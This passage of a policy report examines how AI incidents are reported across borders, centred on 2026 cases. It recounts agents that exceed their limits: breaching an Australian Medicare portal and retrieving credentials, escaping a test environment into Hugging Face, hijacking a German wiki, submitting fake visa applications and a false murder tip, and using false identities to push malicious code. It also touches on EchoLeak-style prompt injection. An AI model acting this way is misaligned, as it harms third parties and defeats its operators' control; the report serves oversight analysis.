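# Cross-border reporting of frontier AI incidents when the developer's home state does not share information

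## Who holds the facts about an AI incident, and how a state can withhold them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse in many fields. An agent is such a model with tools, such as a browser or a user account, that let it carry out a whole task with little supervision. Few countries make these systems, but nearly all use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the American share of notable models developed in 2024 (a wider group than frontier models) at 64.5% and the Chinese share at 24.2%. It adds that harm may occur in a country other than the system's country of origin.

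The home state is where the developer has its headquarters, and it has the most legal power over the developer. An affected state is one whose people, systems or territory an incident harms or endangers. When the two differ, the damage is in the affected state and most of the evidence is in the home state.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set by its operators. Official definitions differ. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm and calls those with only potential harm "AI hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both as incidents and reports that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. In October 2026, three US agencies added the term "SI control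 incident", using "SI" for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the term covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breach its operator's controls, whether or not they cause harm. The same event can therefore be an incident in one country and only a hazard in another, and a government accused of hiding an incident may reply that none occurred under its own rules.

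A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Most of the incidents a government could learn from are probably near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Whether AI incidents follow the same proportions is unknown, but if they are similar, a government that receives reports only of harmful incidents will miss most of what goes wrong.

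### One incident and four holders of evidence

Suppose a developer in Country A is testing an unreleased agent. Its staff ask the agent to compare port charges around the world. The port authority of Country B publishes only some of its charges. The agent looks for the rest, finds a flaw in the authority's booking server, reads internal files, and leaves a small program that queries the server every few seconds. By morning the booking system has almost stopped and ships are waiting outside the harbour. The agent ran on computers that the developer rents from a cloud company in Country C.

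The developer has the fullest record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the evidence that can explain such an event into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. The activity log would contain the staff's instruction, the web pages the agent read, the commands it sent to the port's server and when it sent them, and the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working out what to do). The documentation would identify the exact model version and its settings, the changes since the previous version, and the training data and methods. The tool records would show how the agent reached the port's server and with whose credentials. Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning trace does not always match the process that led to the action.

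A company can hold a record of an incident without having read it. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, the company documented the event only after reviewing its past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies also delete records after a set period. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy, as of 2025, of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detects a violation of its usage rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the companies store nothing by default. If such a customer had been running the agent, there might be no log of the port incident.

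The developer's logs don't show the ships, though. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of criteria for deciding when an event needs an international response on ten documented incidents, with variations. It identified a class of cases in which the developer observes the triggering event but not the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. The harbour master sees the harm but not the event that triggered it.

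The port authority holds valuable evidence in its own server logs, which record incoming requests and outgoing files. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that logs kept by whoever runs an agent are better for explaining its behaviour, while those of the service it touches may be more informative about the effects, so investigators gain by combining them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga advises victims to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs that the agent cannot write to. That advice is sound, but the port's logs would show only traffic from a cloud company's addresses, not whether an AI sent it, whose AI it was, or why. The victim also has to notice that something is wrong before it can investigate. In the Medicare case, the government's systems had failed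 to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The cloud company has only limited knowledge of what its customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) finds that a host has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. From these it can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computation the job took, but it cannot establish finer details without access to the customer's code and data. In the port case it could confirm who rented the machines that night, which is useful mainly because the company is in Country C, outside the home state. Several leading developers run their own data centres, so no separate company holds these records. Even where one does, it may have no duty to tell anyone. Carnegie Endowment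 (2022) found no standard division of responsibility between cloud companies and their customers for notifying the authorities, and they commonly settle the matter by contract.

That leaves the government of Country A, which has whatever its law requires the developer to file, whatever its agencies have learned by other means, and the power to demand more. For an agent still in testing, this can amount to very little. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators must know a system's computing power, capabilities or uses to establish that the law covers it, but they cannot compel disclosure of that information until they have done so.

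### What the affected state needs, and when

Country B does not need everything at once.

| When | What Country B needs to know | Where the answer lies | What makes it sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | What acted on the server, and what it did there | Developer's activity log, port's server log | Usually little, unless the agent was doing military or intelligence work |
| First day | Whether it is still active, and how to stop it | Developer; partly the cloud company | Details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers |
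| First month | Which other organisations the agent reached | Developer's logs across many runs | Other victims' and customers' data; embarrassment |
| First month | Why the agent did it | Reasoning trace, model version, change logs, perhaps the model itself | Trade secrets; weak points in the safeguards |
| Later | Whether the repair works, and whether other models share the fault | Developer, outside testers, rival developers | Competitive position; capabilities of military interest |

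Most of the urgent facts can be shared with little risk. An address, a time, the name of the leftover program and a statement that the agent has stopped would let the port's engineers clean the server, and would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. Information about causes is more sensitive. A state or company that refuses to hand over training records may therefore still have no good reason to refuse to send a first-day message with the urgent facts.

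Even a developer that withholds nothing may need time to find the cause of an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Investigators also cannot simply rerun an incident, because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants raised this difficulty at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST. Reconstruction may require the same model version in the same environment, and sometimes access to the model's internals. In voluntary practices issued in October 2026, NIST and two security agencies therefore asked developers to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up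 a trained model) and environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Public disclosures rarely include that much detail. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack but left out the logs, the reasoning traces and the design of the defences, so an outsider could not determine why the assistant had complied or whether the repair was adequate.

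Developers and states have some good reasons to withhold information. Bengio and colleagues list intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as legitimate grounds for secrecy about training data, but add that the same secrecy can conceal bad practice. Activity logs may also contain users' personal information. Claims of military sensitivity are harder for outsiders to judge. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) observes that states have strategic reasons to conceal which tasks and data they give to AI in diplomatic, intelligence and security work, and that developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. A government might also want to conceal an incident in an ordinary commercial test if the incident revealed a hacking ability that its own agencies would like to use.

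### Reporting, sharing and response

People often use "incident reporting" for any flow of information about AI going wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The duty to report usually comes from law. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It needs no triggering event and depends on trust. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, mostly by the developer's own staff.

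In the port case, reporting means that the developer files a notice with the regulator in Country A. Responding means that its engineers shut down the agent and tell the port's engineers which program to delete. Sharing means that the developer describes to other developers, some weeks later, how the agent got out. Any of these can happen without the others. Filing the report on time, for example, does not remove the program from the port's server. The Forum warns against assuming that a reporting mandate creates the capacity to respond.

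The Forum wants companies to share near misses and other minor warning signs mainly on a voluntary basis, because it argues that broad mandatory triggers would obscure serious cases and discourage candour. This preference is unsurprising, since such mandates would bind the Forum's members, but it has some independent support. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, though they think a mandatory one is possible, and that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment well. The Forum's members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025 and have so far piloted it among themselves, leaving the inclusion of government partners for later. Five competing companies could therefore know about a near miss without any government, including that of an affected state, being told.

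Reporting is similarly limited because it ends with the authority that receives the report. Telling Country B is a separate act, and where no rule requires Country A's regulator to do so, the regulator or its ministers decide case by case. This arrangement is known as consent-based sharing.

### Four ways the facts fail to arrive

Whatever the failure, Country B at first sees only that ships are waiting and nobody has called. But how it should respond depends on what is happening in Country A.

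The government of Country A may not know about the incident, perhaps because its law does not cover agents in testing or because the developer has not yet searched its logs. In that case, neither diplomatic pressure nor a treaty that obliges governments to share what they have will help. A remedy must first get the information to a government. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require their developers to report capabilities and incidents, and that they protect whistleblowers. It warns that without such visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Country B cannot pass laws for Country A, but it can legally require the developer to report directly to Country B as a condition of serving its market.

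A government may also know about an incident and stay silent, perhaps to protect a national champion or to avoid questions about its own supervision. More domestic reporting would not help in this case, because the government already has the information. An obligation on states to notify each other could help, together with a body entitled to ask questions and carry out verification, which means checking a report or rumour against evidence with or without the cooperation of the state concerned. The developer also remains free to disclose the incident when its government is silent. But a system that relies on the developer's goodwill is fragile, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) urges the governments of AI-producing countries to set up reporting regimes and liability protection for developers that disclose, so that what defenders know does not depend on "voluntary disclosure by a single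 firm".

Delay and dilution are harder to recognise. Country A might wait six weeks to send a message, or promptly send one that mentions "irregular traffic" but leaves out the agent. Early reports are thin even when everyone is honest, and the Forum cautions that deadlines which assume the causes have already been analysed produce unreliable reports. Wei and Heim suggest reporting severe incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and details added later. If states reported to each other this way, dilution would become visible, because a message that is acceptable on the first day would be plainly inadequate a month later. The required contents also need precise wording. Wei and Heim recount that when rules were unclear about which safety documents to hand over, American car manufacturers gave regulators misleading answers and denied defects, in one case before recalling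 cars for the same problem.

Finally, Country A may forbid the developer to speak, by classifying the incident or through the terms of a defence contract. This is foreseeable for AI incidents but not clearly documented; the closest recorded example is the contractual pressure around classified work. A reporting duty imposed directly by Country B works when Country A is merely silent, but here it would conflict with Country A's prohibition, and the developer would probably obey the state that can arrest its executives. Country B would have to rely on evidence beyond Country A's reach, such as the port's own logs, the cloud company's records in Country C, or traces that outside researchers detect. Alternatively, Country B could obtain a narrow exception in advance, under which Country A agrees that secrecy will never cover the few facts needed to stop an ongoing incident.

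## How news of the 2026 incidents reached other governments

A milder version of the hypothetical incident at Country B's port happened in Australia in June 2026. An OpenAI agent got into a government statistics website without permission, and the government didn't know until OpenAI sent an email 83 days later. The record of who knew what and when is unusually full because the minister responsible tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November.

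### The Medicare portal

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement, reports that the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from the public health insurer, and reached internal files as well as public ones. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

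Most of the dates below come from Information Age's summary of the tabled documents. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) is the source for the report to the cyber security centre, HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* is the source for the meeting on 1 September, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* is the source for the technical briefing.

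| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| July | After an intrusion at the company Hugging Face, OpenAI starts to review its earlier agent runs | – |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles; the breach does not come up | 74 |
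| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
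| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Press accounts differ on some of the dates. KBIA dates the breach to 18 July, a month too late. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the discovery on 11 August, which may well be right, since the documents show only that the security team had written up the incident by 12 August. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* and other reports give a delay of 84 days, which runs from the American date of the breach (18 June) to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same time zone.

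### Where the 92 days went

OpenAI had no record of the incident until 54 days after the breach, and it told no one in Australia for another 29 days. The news then took nine days to pass through the Australian government to the Prime Minister's office.

A reporting deadline could not have shortened the 54 days, because a deadline runs only from the moment the company knows of the incident. OpenAI reviewed its old runs only because of the incident at Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Without the Hugging Face incident, the Australian government might therefore still not know about the breach.

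Monitoring would shorten this period. OpenAI says that its present systems would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review, and that it has since cut these research environments off from the live internet. A law could require such monitoring, or require a developer to search its old logs once one serious incident has come to light. Searching old logs is expensive. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 of the processors that run AI models, to go through some 50 petabytes of records. Few smaller developers could match that. A deadline that starts at discovery also discourages companies from looking, because a company that finds an incident must report it by a set date and may be fined, while one that never looks faces no deadline.

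OpenAI then took 29 days to notify the agency, the kind of delay that a reporting deadline is meant to prevent. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports. Kwon told the hearing much the same, and added that the company now thinks it better to inform the affected party with partial information. Some checking is reasonable before a company tells a foreign government that the company's software has broken into its systems, but it is hard to see what four weeks of checking achieved. The email was five paragraphs long. It named the service the model had entered, said that the model had read parts of internal files and written a small test file, and offered to brief the agency's security staff. It also said that the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials,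 meaning passwords or keys. Yet OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology it published 18 days later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online's account. The first notice was apparently wrong on a point that matters a good deal to whoever has to secure the server.

The flaw also seems to have stayed open all this time, since Services Australia's testers confirmed it on 15 September. For four weeks, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner didn't know about. Somebody with worse intentions could have found it too. By 12 August, OpenAI presumably had most of the facts needed to close it.

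If Australian law had required notice within three days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The delay between breach and notice would still have been 57 days, rather than 83. Even this improvement depends on when the three-day period begins. If it began only once the company had confirmed the facts, OpenAI could have sent the same email on the same day and complied.

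### Nine days inside the receiving government

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. Staff check the inbox once a day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, conceded that the inbox could be managed better, and Tom's Hardware adds that it tends to attract hoaxes. The email arrived in the early hours of a Thursday, and the cyber security team found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Validation began after the weekend. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw, and the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the country's signals intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute first heard about it four days after that.

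Some of the nine-day delay was justified. An agency that receives an unexpected email about an AI model inside its server should check that it is genuine, and this took only about two working days. The wording probably didn't help, because OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which is what people normally report to that address, and the staff handled it as one. The avoidable delays were the day and a half the email sat in the inbox, the weekend, and the four days the news took to reach the top of government after it was confirmed.

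If the law had named one office to receive reports, with someone on duty at 2.42 am and instructions on whom to call, most of the nine-day delay might have been avoided. Kwon drew a similar lesson for his company, which in future wants to make sure that several parts of a government hear at once. A reporting deadline would have made no difference, because it binds the sender.

Even after the notice had reached the right people, the Australian government depended on OpenAI for the facts. Gallagher said that the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that Marles assured the public on 24 September that the agent had used three other Australian websites only as an ordinary visitor might. OpenAI gave a less reassuring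 account on 28 September. A crime statistics service in New South Wales had returned internal configuration data and logs to the model. Agents had queried a health reporting system in Victoria in a way its owners may not have allowed. Attempts to get round the access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare had failed. None of this was grave, and the difference between the accounts does not imply that anyone was being misleading. But the government had only its own server logs when it gave its assurance, and OpenAI, which had the agents' full records, then had to qualify it.

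The tabled messages show that officials in Canberra also worried that OpenAI would go public before the government was ready. On 16 September, six days after the email, the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (behaviour that its operators did not intend), along with six cases that did not include the Australian one. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Delaying publication makes sense because a post about an unrepaired server is useful to attackers, but that is no reason to delay telling the server's owner privately.

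OpenAI has since become faster at notifying governments. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, it alerted the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, in the week before the hearing. Kwon described the company's notices as "voluntary actions" and said it had been trying to work out a standard for them. OpenAI therefore chose to report faster, under heavy public pressure, and could in principle reverse that choice.

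### What Australia plans to require

On the day he announced the breach, Albanese set up a taskforce under his department. Its members were the cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. It had to judge whether existing procedures suited AI-related cyber incidents and consider law enforcement and legislative responses. One question was whether OpenAI had broken any existing law. Government sources thought this unlikely at that early stage, according to a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC relayed in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

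The review produced 18 recommendations, and on 10 November the government accepted all of them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the plan. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to do six things:

- keep security controls in place through all stages of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
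- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt as standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with significant penalties and with technical help from the AI Safety Institute.

In the Medicare case, the notification duty addresses the 29 days. The duty to keep controls in place during development could address part of the 54 days, if the final text covers the monitoring of agents in internal tests. The review also recommends that the government consider reporting of misaligned behaviour itself, as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. This breadth is sensible because the Medicare breach did little damage, and a law that required reports only of serious harm might have missed it.

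Neither "rapidly" nor "immediately", the word used in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, sets a deadline in hours. The announcement also came with no draft bill, start date or thresholds for deciding which companies the law would cover. In September the government had hoped to introduce a bill before the end of the year and pass it early in 2027.

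Two of the recommendations conflict. The review asks the government to explore protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, but also new criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the offence would apply to developers who did not take reasonable measures to stop a model's harmful actions. A company will be careful about what it writes in a report that could be used as evidence against it. One common response is a limited-use rule, which restricts what authorities may do with a report's contents, but Piper Alderman points out that the November announcement does not mention one. OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

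### The other incidents of the year

The Hugging Face intrusion came to light before the Australian one, although it happened later. Hugging Face runs a site where AI developers store and share code. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's internal systems. Both companies are American, so no foreign government had an obvious claim to be told first. The case matters here mainly because it led OpenAI to conduct the review that found the Australian breach, and led Anthropic, a rival developer, to search hundreds of millions of its own transcripts.

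Anthropic's search found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP report, calls the three "unidentified". Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the search had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Australia got this answer because Anthropic appeared before the committee. A government without such a hearing would have learned from the news only that three organisations had been affected, and could not have told whether one of them was its own hospital or ministry. Anthropic may have told the three victims privately.

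In the German case, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a communally edited German site, and used it as a message board. Reuters reported the finding. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after that report, and said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency around unintended AI*, 2026). Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach more than three weeks before that date, but the email to Canberra was not sent until 10 September.

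By the October hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents, far more than the handful of named cases. These notices go to victims, not to governments. That hardly mattered in the Medicare case, because the victim was a government agency, but the news still took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The premiers of New South Wales and Victoria, whose agencies the OpenAI models had also visited, said they had heard about it from Albanese. When the victim is a private firm, its government hears about the incident only if the firm reports it, and the firm may have reasons not to, such as embarrassment or concern about customers and insurers. Several firms in one country could each receive a notice about the same fault without anyone in that country's government being able to connect them.

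### What Washington knew

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so the United States is the home state in all of these cases. The public accounts do not establish whether the US government knew about the Medicare breach before the Australian government did. Albanese said the news went from OpenAI to Services Australia, then to the cyber security centre, the minister and himself. He did not include any American agency in that chain. He also said there had been no notification at all before 10 September. He was complaining about the company, but taken literally, his statement also rules out an earlier warning from the US government.

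The absence of a warning could mean that the US government did not know about the incident, or that part of it knew by late August and kept the information to itself. The first explanation is plausible because OpenAI was only testing the model internally and had itself overlooked the incident until August. Australian documents could show that a warning arrived, but not what the US government knew and did not send. The remaining possibility, that the US government forbade OpenAI to speak, seems unlikely because OpenAI wrote to the agency, briefed officials, apologised in public and sent an executive to Sydney to answer questions.

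The 2026 cases are good evidence that developers were slow to report incidents and that a duty to report was missing, but not that a government refused to share what it had. The record does not support citing the Medicare breach as proof of American secrecy.

Australia was also well placed to be told about such an incident. It is a close intelligence partner of the United States, and the US government had no evident motive to withhold the information from an ally. OpenAI wanted very large data centres in Australia, with one already under construction outside Sydney, so it had strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the Australian government. A country that OpenAI did not need, or that the US government did not trust, could expect to wait longer than 83 days.

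## What the United States and China make their own developers report

The US government has also learned late, and from a developer, what an AI agent had done on its systems. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the department's public web form in August, and one in May. Nobody had processed them, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, which relays a report by the news site Axios. Another false submission, a made-up tip about a killing, went to the Philadelphia police and was undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. A home state that learns this late about incidents in its own departments can hardly warn other countries sooner, so its reporting requirements for developers matter.

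### Federal law

At the start of December 2026, no US federal statute required developers to report AI incidents as such, though some cybersecurity rules came close. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists two already in force: cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and listed companies must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of deciding that an incident is material to investors.

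A much wider reporting rule is pending under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It would require all but small companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty depends on a regulation that the cybersecurity agency CISA has yet to publish. CISA sent the final text to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect early in 2027.

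These rules are aimed at the victims of cyberattacks. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's server has suffered no intrusion, so the server's owner would normally be the one to file a CIRCIA report. An Australian agency that owns the server has no reason to file with CISA. Unless the final text differs substantially from the proposal, the federal government probably would not have received a CIRCIA report about the Medicare breach.

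Stock market filings do have the advantage that anyone, including a foreign government, can read them. But the US Attorney General can have a company delay such a filing on grounds of national security or public safety. This is a small existing example of a home state ordering silence, although the delay applies only to the public filing and does not stop the company from warning a victim privately.

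The US government used to require more reporting. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order suggests that a president could require incident reports without new legislation, although it dealt more with tests than with incidents and no court ruled on this use of the Act.

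Developers also give officials some information voluntarily. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have agreed to let NIST's AI centre test models before release. An order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for such tests and ruled out compulsory approval. These tests show officials what a model can do shortly before the public gets it, but they would not have revealed what an experimental model inside OpenAI did in the early hours of 19 June.

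### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force's leaders said that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was a critical national security duty and not optional. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning that "delayed notification will not be tolerated". They wanted Anthropic to be open with the affected bodies and the public, and to make amends.

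A task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement, but some news outlets reported this one as a new legal requirement. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* does so in its headline, though the article adds that the statement specified no way of monitoring compliance and no sanction. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September also seems to carry no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, although Trump called it "morally binding".

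Clayton has said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Both enforce existing law. The Commission could pursue a company that hid an incident after promising its customers it would disclose them, but it would have a harder time pursuing one that kept quiet without having made such a promise.

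The position may change within months. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cites the visa applications as an example of why the task force is considering mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until mid-February 2027. However, its charter refers to strengthening the federal response under existing authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force therefore doesn't seem to be preparing for a new statute.

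Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is designing a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Having a defence official design it could affect what foreign governments learn. Once a defence or intelligence agency has a report, officials may classify it or mix it with classified material. Releasing it abroad then takes a formal decision, even if the developer's original contained no secrets. Intelligence agencies have well-used channels to close allies, so Australia might hear about an incident sooner than it did in September, though countries outside the alliance might not be told at all.

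### The voluntary practices of 16 October

The guidance on "control incidents" from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) is the most detailed federal text on what a developer should report, and to whom. It also covers near misses, which the agencies define as events that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. According to National Law Review's account of the reporting steps, a developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their technical staff. The developer should then meet any legal duties that apply and, after that, voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

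The first step is not restricted to American victims, so a developer that followed the guidance in the port case would write to the port authority of Country B. But the government of Country B is not itself a recipient, so it would still have to rely on a private victim to pass the message on.

The American definition sets a usefully low threshold. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real online projects and people. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. Events like these still fit the definition if they count as "significant".

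The definition does not, however, cover cases where an outsider hijacks the agent. The agencies count an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions as following instructions, so EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's assistant described earlier, would not be a control incident. The distinction is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know whether a model departs from its orders unprompted, but it is of little use to a harbour master, whose ships have to wait outside the port in either case.

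### California and New York

The binding duties come from individual US states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model. The statute recognises four kinds:

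- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

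For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

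OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the Medicare breach is a fair test of the law. The breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. The agent bypassed an Australian website's access controls, but nothing published so far suggests that it deceived OpenAI in doing so. The breach was therefore probably not a critical safety incident, and California was not entitled to a report. The same applies to the visa applications. Only the fourth kind of incident covers near misses, and it is narrowly worded.

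Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The summaries give California some information about unreleased systems, though much less than activity logs would.

The statute lets the Office or the state's Attorney General transmit a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after weighing trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It neither authorises nor expressly forbids sending a report to a foreign government. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a foreign ministry could not use that law to get a copy. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary with anonymised and aggregated information, which may help a foreign government see trends but not find out whether its own port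 was involved.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require faster reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and those changes narrowed what developers must report. The version that the legislature first passed also required a report when a model acted autonomously without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An Australian breach might have qualified under that wording. The final law requires reports in much the same circumstances as California's and, like California's, makes no provision for passing them to foreign governments.

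### Bills and preemption

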